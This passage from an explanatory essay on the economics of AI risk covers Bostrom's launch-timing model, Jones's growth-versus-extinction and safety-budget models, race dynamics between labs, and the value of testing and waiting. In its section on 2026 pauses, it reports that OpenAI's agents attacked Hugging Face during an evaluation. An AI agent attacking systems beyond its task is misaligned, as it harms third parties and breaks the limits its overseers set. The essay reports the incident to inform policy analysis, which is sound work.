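If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Discounting at the 3 percent rate that Bostrom uses in later versions lowers the original 97 percent limit to about 44 percent, assuming constant yearly death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. Bostrom also allows for people valuing the next ten years of life more than ten years in the distant future, which makes the planner more cautious.

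Life expectancy is a poor guide to a choice like this because the average is the same whether everyone faces a 97 percent chance of death or 97 percent of people are certain to die. Hardly anyone would approve a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people. Bostrom presents the 97 percent figure as the result of a very simple model. In many of his later models, he recommends a short pause before full deployment.

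### Who gains and who bears the risk

Because v(c) rises with consumption, richer people would accept less risk for the same growth. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years. If both expect 10 percent growth, the poorer person would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent, and the richer person only about 0.8 percent. Societies may behave the same way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes models in which countries give up more growth for safety as they become wealthier, especially if curvature is high.

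The poorer person's gamble makes sense only if they share in the growth. If their consumption grows at 2 percent while other people's grows at 10, the highest risk they should accept falls from 4 to 0.8 percent. Everyone bears the risk of extinction, but the gains may go mainly to people who own AI companies or use AI often. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median value regular users placed on AI was about $37 a month higher than the median for infrequent users. In the health experiment, patients without the chatbot gained nothing when their doctors also saw patients who had it. *Directional AI Advice* concludes that unequal access may lead directly to unequal benefits.

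Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. But Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote the reply *Full speed ahead*, calls the push for speed "abhorrent" and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

Growiec and Prettner also suspect that the political leaders and heads of AI companies who make the decision are much more willing to gamble than the average person. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept an even higher risk.

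A net total leaves all of this out. In the invented example, option A is worth $19 billion whether the benefits go to the people who face the added risk or to others. An analyst can at least report the gains and risks for each group alongside the total, so that decision-makers know who would be harmed by a mistake.

### Testing Jones's model

Jones describes the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the model works. With log utility, the best decision is to run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 percent and not to run it at all if the risk is 2 percent. The growth rate is an assumption too. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection for 2035 amounts to about 0.15 percent of extra growth a year. At that rate, the planner should start the AI only if the yearly extinction risk is below 0.15 ÷ 6 = 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000. This threshold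 doesn't depend on the curvature of the utility function, because a year of life is worth six years' consumption today in every version of the model.

The simple model also assumes that growth stops when AI use stops. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, added 2 percent growth without AI. With curvature (γ) close to 1, 10 percent growth under AI and a yearly risk of 1 percent, this cut the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2, ordinary growth is enough to make the planner reject the AI altogether, because it raises incomes without the added risk.

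Houlden also considered a six-month pause that would cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause usually did more harm than good because it delayed growth. But a separate calculation of the best length for a pause contained a coding error, and pausing is better in some cases in the corrected version where it was not in the original. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk.

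The fixed ceiling on welfare is another doubtful assumption. Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that new products can raise it, since a rich person today can buy medicines that no amount of money could have bought 1,000 years ago. Suppose AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 in the version with γ = 2. Infinite wealth would then justify a 25 percent risk, instead of 14 percent, compared with staying at today's level of 6 forever.

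Growiec and Prettner reach much stricter limits with a similar model. At 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, their planner accepts an extinction risk of about 45 percent with log utility, 0.28 percent with a curvature of 1.5, and about 1 in 100,000 with a curvature of 2. Jones's limit at a curvature of 2 is 4.9 percent, which is thousands of times higher.

Most of that gap comes from where they set the zero point of welfare. Jones chose it so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, in line with the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at subsistence, the least a person can survive on. Their results imply that they treat today's consumption as about 47,000 times subsistence. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, far more than people's behavior suggests. If today's consumption were 50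 times subsistence, the limit would be about 1 percent. A planner with high curvature is still cautious, but the most extreme limits come largely from this choice of zero point.

How the planner treats future people can change the answer just as much. Jones's planner counts everyone who will ever live, but gives less weight to later years. When Jones reduced that discounting, the cutoff for an AI that brings infinite consumption fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ = 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the AI also halved the death rate, the cutoff rose to 91 percent. With births per person unchanged, longer lives make the population grow faster, and the planner counts all the additional people as a benefit.

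*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, tests other ways of valuing a larger population, assuming that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. If welfare rises in proportion to the number of people, the acceptable extinction risk is 52 percent. If each additional person adds less welfare than the one before, it can fall to 8 percent. Bostrom avoids the question by counting only people already alive, which removes one of the main reasons for treating extinction as worse than a very large number of deaths. Jones's model has a related weakness, because it treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones accepts that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify lower cutoffs.

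## Deciding whether to wait

So far, the invented company has decided once, using what it knows today. It could also wait until it knows more. Waiting is most valuable when the company cannot undo a release and will soon learn something that could change its decision.

Suppose an open-weight release has a 90 percent chance of bringing $10 billion and a 10 percent chance of costing $60 billion. Its expected net benefit is $3 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose a year of research would show which case is true, and the delay would reduce the gain to $9 billion. A developer that waits will release only in the good case, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = $8.1 billion on average. Releasing now is therefore better only if its expected net benefit is above $8.1 billion, rather than merely above zero as in the ordinary test.

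This higher standard no longer applies if either condition fails. If the developer could withdraw the model when the bad news arrived, after only $2 billion of damage, releasing now would be worth $8.8 billion, more than waiting. If the research produced no new information, waiting would be worth only $2.1 billion. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

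Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology is, and some sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely.

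A sector should switch when its yearly gain in output exceeds

μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck),

where μ is the chance that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the main example, μ starts at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. With λ at 5 percent and η at 50 percent, the three multiply to 1 in 200 a year. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table applies the formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

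| Year | Chance that a disaster will come | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The planner in this model is not averse to risk, so the slow start comes from irreversibility and learning. Surprisingly, the faster-growing technology takes longer to reach every sector. The damage it could cause grows with its capabilities, and its future benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces their total value.

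The switching dates are sensitive to how good the new technology is at the start. Both technologies are equally good in year 0, so switching then gains nothing. If the new one started 20 percent better and grew at 2.6 percent, the first sectors would switch in about year 3 instead of year 18, although full adoption would still take about 35 years. The growth result also reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

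A more doubtful assumption for AI is that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use might teach more, or might increase the risk. If developers learn mainly from use, as OpenAI hoped to do with its GPT-5.6 preview, a small, reversible release is better than no release.

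In the model, companies would also adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage and the uses that are worst for society may be very profitable. A tax that is the same for every sector slows adoption but doesn't change which sectors go first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeps it out of the most dangerous ones until a set date.

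### What a test is worth

The invented company doesn't have decades to wait. It needs to know how many days or weeks of testing option A, general release, deserves.

Option A's added risk of 1 in 10,000 is an average. Suppose it hides a 0.5 percent chance that the true risk is 1 in 100. In that case the expected loss is $100 billion, and after subtracting the $20 billion benefit, the release costs society $80 billion. A perfect test would reveal the danger, and the company would keep the model in-house. The test is therefore worth

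0.005 × $80 billion = $0.4 billion.

Option A is worth about $385 million a week, so the company should delay by about one week at most for this test. If the chance of the dangerous case were 5 percent, the test would be worth $4 billion, which would justify a delay of about ten weeks.

An imperfect test is worth less because it misses some dangerous models and stops some safe ones. If it catches 80 percent of dangerous models, the $0.4 billion falls to $0.32 billion. If it also fails 1 percent of safe models, the company loses about $0.19 billion in benefits on average. The test is then worth $0.13 billion, or a little over two days' benefits.

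If the test fails 5 percent of safe models, more than nine out of ten models that fail will be safe, and false alarms will cost more than the test saves. The company would do better to ignore the result, so the test is worth nothing. The test becomes useful again if the company responds to a failure with a four-week investigation that establishes whether the model is safe. A false alarm then costs about $1.5 billion instead of $19.5 billion, and the first test is worth about $0.25 billion.

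These figures assume that the company would leave a dangerous model in service for the whole year. If monitoring revealed the danger after a month and the company withdrew the model, the dangerous case would cost about $6.7 billion, and a perfect test before release would be worth only $33 million. A developer cannot withdraw open weights, so testing them before release is worth more. Even for option A, the $33 million figure applies only if the warning comes before the disaster.

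### What waiting costs

The $385 million a week should already include the value of any lives the model would save, so adding those deaths separately would count them twice. For more powerful AI, preventable deaths could be the greatest harm from delay. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. If an AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, releasing it a week later would result in about 11,900 more deaths. Clinical trials would postpone the benefits, but a week's delay at the start could still delay every later step by a week.

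Rivals limit how much a delay can improve safety. Stephen Casper told Harvard Gazette that open models "pretty reliably stay about six months behind" closed ones. If so, a company that holds back a model for a year may keep its capabilities from attackers for only six months. The delay still helps if defenders use those six months to repair their software, but the second six months help much less.

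### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom found that a 97 percent risk could be acceptable when comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Most of his paper is about when to launch. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. If the patient waits, a better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first.

In the basic timing model, 1 in 40 people die each year before superintelligence (m₀) and 1 in 1,400 die each year after it (m₁). Safety work reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone at a steady rate r. Waiting is worthwhile until the lives lost to ordinary causes outweigh the further fall in risk, which happens when the remaining risk is

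p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If safety work halves the risk every year, r is 0.69 and the planner should launch when the risk falls to 3.4 percent. The next table lists the best waiting times for different rates of safety progress.

| Risk at the start | 1% of remaining risk removed each year | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
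| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Risk at which waiting should stop | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The wait is longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the initial risk is extreme.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A pause that comes too early could leave people unwilling to pause again later. A badly enforced one could also move development to secret programmes or less cautious countries.

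A planner can keep testing a system, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones, instead of fixing a launch date. In Bostrom's version, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time. Such tests help when the risk is large, but a system with a 1-in-100 risk would pass 99 times out of 100. For the hypothetical option A, one such test would be worth about $3 million, which is less than two hours of that option's benefits.

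Critics mostly object to what the calculation counts. Häggström says it leaves out future generations and people's concern for them. He also thinks developers of superintelligence should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building it. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic argued that AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by letting a few powerful people dominate everyone else forever. Others asked why the main analysis gave so little attention to slower but safer ways of extending life.

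Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is one part of a plausible moral view, not a position to adopt all things considered, and agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In an introductory note, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and explains that he left a planned analysis of how to minimise existential risk for future work. Without that analysis, the table's waiting times are too short for anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

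### Why companies race

A company that wants to wait may think competition makes that impossible. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. With more rivals, a cautious firm is more likely to lose, and its caution protects nobody if a careless rival finishes first. Dividing the same total resources among more firms therefore leads them to spend a larger share on speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe.

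Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose a rival will race whatever a company does, with a 20 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the company's $100 billion business. If the company stays out, it expects to lose $20 billion. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 22 percent, but the company has an even chance of winning a $25 billion prize if there is no disaster:

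(0.5 × 0.78 × $25 billion) − (0.22 × $100 billion) ≈ −$12 billion.

Even a company that was certain to win would expect to lose $2.5 billion, but it would still race because staying out is worse. If neither company raced, neither would lose anything.

A credible commitment can change this. If one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too (UChicago Harris, 2026), but the commitment must be one the firm cannot easily drop. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. The model also suggests that firms may sincerely want regulation while they race, because a rule that binds everyone removes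 the pressure to cut corners.

Limiting computing power is a less reliable remedy. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because each firm can do more safety work.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race, because the same loss appears in every player's calculation and cancels out. That would be true if joining the race didn't change the chance of disaster, but in the example above it raises the chance from 20 to 22 percent. A decision-maker who would lose more than about $490 billion should therefore stay out. A company worth $100 billion cannot lose that much, but a government that counts everyone's losses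 can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may not be in a country's own interest, because it increases the risk and makes opponents more likely to race.

Restraint can be profitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose risk depends on how far the leading model is ahead of safety research. In one example, developing at full speed would increase both firms' profits by 4 percent a year, and safety research advances at half the firms' full speed. The firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever if the effective yearly chance of disaster is above 2 percent. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by slowing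 down.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide a new model until deployment can build a large lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore emphasise openness about what firms have developed internally.

Competition can make companies release too early, but *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may also hold back too long so that it can learn from a rival's experiments instead of running its own.

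Compulsory waiting periods can also backfire. In a preliminary model by Qi, a firm must stop improving its AI system once it announces that the system is ready. Firms respond to a required delay by announcing earlier, so the public gets a worse system on the same date. A minimum safety standard works better because a firm gains nothing by announcing before its system meets the standard. But the result depends on that freeze, and a delay that allows repairs, like the two weeks before GPT-5.6's public release, can still improve safety.

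### Pausing and pacing in 2026

OpenAI slowed its AI development on its own in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company used the time to strengthen its security and monitoring, which it said significantly hindered its research. Chief executive Sam Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

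In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a wider slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. He says researchers can learn much more from today's models, and AI is increasingly helping to build its successors. He believes an extra year or two of safety work could "greatly reduce" the risk. Bostrom's late pause rests on the same reasoning, but Amodei doesn't estimate the reduction, so readers can't compare it with the losses from the delay.

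The plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The first step matters most for the racing problem because evaluators could make promises credible and stop rivals from hiding their progress. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this step immediately and that Altman promised to do the same. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

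Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to prevent China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, and supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. China may see little reason to join an arrangement that preserves the United States' lead.

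Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The essay rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

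## Setting the safety budget

Both waiting and spending money can make a release safer. The rule for a safety budget is to keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of risk reduction.

Under option A of the invented example, safeguards stop 90 percent of the help the model would give attackers. Without safeguards the expected loss would be $10 billion a year, so stopping one more percentage point is worth $100 million. Suppose the first extra point costs $20 million and each later point costs twice as much as the one before. The first three points cost $20 million, $40 million and $80 million, so all three are worth buying. The fourth would cost $160 million, which is more than the $100 million it would save. The best extra budget is therefore $140 million, which raises the share stopped to 93 percent and cuts the expected loss by $300 million.

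*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same rule to a country that faces a risk of extinction and, unlike the hypothetical company, does not know what each step will achieve.

### Jones's formula

*The AI Dilemma* analyzes how much risk people should accept in return for growth. The later paper takes AI development as given and analyzes how much to spend on making AI safer.

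One person stands in for the whole population. This person has an income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the person's remaining life is worth V, which β discounts to the present. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

Another dollar of safety spending costs u′(c) in lost welfare today. It also lowers the risk by −δ′(x), which is worth −δ′(x) × βV. At the best budget the two are equal:

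u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

x ÷ c = [−δ′(x) × x ÷ δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV ÷ (c × u′(c))].

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the left side is s/(1 − s). The formula then reads

s/(1 − s) = responsiveness of risk to spending × risk × value of remaining life in years of consumption.

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first tried cautious values: a responsiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000 a year).

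0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

On these values the best budget is about 1.8 percent of GDP, or some $550 billion in the United States.

### The full model

Risk and responsiveness both change as spending rises, so Jones also built a model with an explicit curve for the risk. The last column of the table gives the ranges for later simulations.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
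| Share of that risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones also set the curvature of utility at 2, discounted the future by 1 percent a year and gave no weight to future generations. If people spend z years' worth of GDP in total, the baseline risk falls to

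0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ᶻ.

Spending one year's worth of GDP on safety cuts the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's worth cuts it only to 0.625 percent. Enthoven's office found the same diminishing returns in nuclear forces. The next table gives Jones's results when one input changes and the others stay at baseline.

| Case | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
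| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of a life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The best budget is below the baseline when spending works badly, because the money achieves little, and also when it works very well, because the country needs less of it.

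Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges above. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year across the simulations. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate condition for this is

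effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1.

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, here 0.5. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of that risk. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the risk arrives, and after discounting Jones values those at about 120 years of consumption. Removing a 0.5 percent risk is therefore worth 0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP. The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. The country should spend nothing if safety work were a fifth as effective, which would lower the result to 0.6, or if the starting risk were 0.1 percent, which would lower it to 0.3.

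### A problem with the totals

The baseline budget costs about four times what it gains, which is strange for a budget that is supposed to be the best one. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years uses 1.58 years of GDP. It cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth 0.33% × 120, or about 0.4 years of GDP.

The discrepancy comes from how the condition above treats the ten years of spending. Jones's risk curve includes the effect of all ten years, but the equation for the best budget counts only one year of lost consumption as the cost. Counting all ten years of cost reduces the 3 to 0.3, or 0.42 without Jones's approximation. On the baseline inputs, the first dollar then buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero.

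Solving Jones's equations again with the full cost also shows that spending is worthwhile only if the extinction risk is above about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the median answer from one group in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best budget is about 8 percent of GDP a year. No spending is justified in more than four fifths of the simulated runs, compared with a third in the paper. The cautious 1.8 percent is also a total for the whole period, so over ten years it comes to 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $55 billion.

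These corrections are large, but they don't rule out a large budget, because the results also depend on an input Jones had to assume.

### What a dollar of safety buys

Nobody has measured how much safety spending lowers the risk of extinction. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked what Jones had assumed about this. Jones assumed that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and ran simulations covering almost every value from none of it to all of it. The range reflects how uncertain the effect is, but the average of the runs still rests on assumed values rather than measured ones.

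The shape of the curve matters as much as the range. On the baseline curve, the first $100 billion would cut a 1 percent risk by only about 1 in 90,000. It would probably do better than that if funders began with the cheapest and most obvious work. Break-even analysis avoids the curve altogether. The lives of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, come to $3,400 trillion, so $100 billion is worth spending if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least

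$100 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 1 in 34,000.

In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion on AI safety, a third of 1 percent of GDP, straightforward to justify. That is reasonable for anyone who thinks the money could reduce a 1 percent risk to 0.997 percent, but whether it could is a judgement about research that nobody has done yet.

Safety spending could also increase the risk. The same commenter observed that many people who try to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which may speed up the development of the next model. If the harm from such work outweighed the gain, responsiveness would be negative and any budget would be too large.

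Safety is also difficult to treat as a separate purchase. Lashkari (2025) pointed out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. If a safety measure slows a useful model, its cost includes the lost benefits, which don't appear in research budgets.

### Covid, asteroids and the value of everyone's life

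Jones compared AI risk to the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice looks reasonable. Lashkari called the parallel thought-provoking but noted that Covid clearly killed people and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while the risk from AI is more speculative and the right investments are less clear.

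Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that 4 percent may not have been the right amount. The comparison only motivates the argument, since neither the formula nor the simulations use the Covid figures. Both do use the $10 million value of a statistical life, which is harder to defend when the risk is extinction.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compared that value with US spending on asteroid defence. A large asteroid, like a disastrous AI, could kill everyone. She estimated that about $3 billion of spending cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected deaths prevented, at roughly $0.75 million each. Her comparable figure from Jones's paper is $7.5 million, ten times as much. At $0.75 million per life, $100 billion of AI safety work would have to cut the chance of extinction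 by about 1 in 2,550 instead of 1 in 34,000.

The asteroid figure is based on what a government spent, which may differ from what its citizens want. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. She suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. If the second explanation is right, the low spending is a mistake to correct, not a guide to the right value. Jones tested a value of $5 million, but nothing near $0.75 million.

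Chevalier nevertheless accepts that society should invest significantly more in reducing the risk. Jones took the same view in January 2026, telling Gilson (2026) that the right budget was at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Platypus Economics notes that the paper predates Jones's move to Anthropic.

### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify spending heavily to prevent extinction without appealing to the people who would otherwise never be born, as most arguments for such spending do. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and count only American deaths.

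They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the chance of one at 17 percent over the next century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a world of 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.

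0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only their lives are counted.

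Their own best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, making its benefits more than five times its cost. With a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit-cost ratio rises above 20.

The calculation depends on how much the package reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but it is an appeal to judgement. The calculation also depends on the value placed on a life. At Chevalier's $0.75 million, the benefit would fall from $646 billion to about $69 billion, well below the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a milder objection, based on the $50,000 that American health analysts often use for a year of life in good health. Updating that figure to $100,000 gives a benefit of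 $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

Most of the package's money would go to preventing and detecting pandemics, while AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion over the decade. On the $646 billion valuation, the AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. This test is much easier to meet than Jones's because it applies to a small first investment rather than a tenth of the economy.

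Jones finds that counting one future generation, as large as today's population and with whole lives ahead of it, raises the best budget from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. After the correction for the cost of all ten years, counting that generation lowers the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile from 2.4 percent to below 0.8 percent. At the baseline risk of 1 percent, spending is therefore worthwhile only if that generation is counted.

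Shulman and Thornley warn against going much further. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice by living people. A government that believed this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would remove it. They argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much and could keep voters' support. People who care more about the distant future can still persuade other citizens to pay for additional measures, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

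### Why companies spend too little

A company would set a smaller safety budget than society would, even if it knew what each dollar bought. In the invented example, stopping one more percentage point of the model's help to attackers is worth $100 million to society but only $1 million to the company, because the most the company can lose is a hundredth of society's loss. The company would refuse the first step, which costs $20 million per point, although society should buy three steps. Customers, employees and regulators may push the company to spend more, but they would have to make safety worth 20 times as much to it before it bought the first step.

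Safety research has another drawback for the company that pays for it, and the race between companies makes it worse. If the company publishes a better way to control AI systems, its rivals can use the method without sharing the cost. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals' models stay dangerous, and its own employees and customers would still die in a disaster that a rival caused.

Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that train and run AI models and using the revenue for safety research. This would pay for work that no single company wants to fund. But a careful developer would pay the same tax as a careless one with the same number of chips, so the tax wouldn't give either a reason to release models more safely.

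Governments have a similar problem with one another. Chevalier notes that poorer countries could rely on American safety research, or respond to American limits by taking more risks themselves. Shulman and Thornley see an opportunity for countries to fund safety together. A $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than the $646 billion it gained, but could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

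### Comparing projects

A funder with a fixed budget needs to know which projects reduce risk the most per dollar. Suppose three projects would each lower the chance of a disaster that kills a million people.

| Invented project | Cost | Reduction in the chance of disaster | Cost per expected death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing safeguards | $20 million | 2 in 100,000 | $1 million |
| Monitoring for misuse | $50 million | 2.5 in 100,000 | $2 million |
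| Speculative research | $30 million | 1 in 100,000 | $3 million |

The research has a 1-in-10 chance of working, and would cut the chance of disaster by 10 in 100,000 if it worked. All three projects cost less than $10 million per death prevented, so a funder with $100 million should pay for them all. With $70 million, the best choice is to fund testing and monitoring. Testing is slightly better value than the airbags in the first section.

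These averages don't show where the next dollar should go. If another $20 million for testing would cut the chance by only 0.5 in 100,000, that testing would cost $4 million per death prevented, and the funder should pay for the research first. The cost per death prevented also depends on what would happen without the grant. If there is an even chance that somebody else would pay for the testing, the grant achieves half as much on average, and the cost doubles from $1 million to $2 million.

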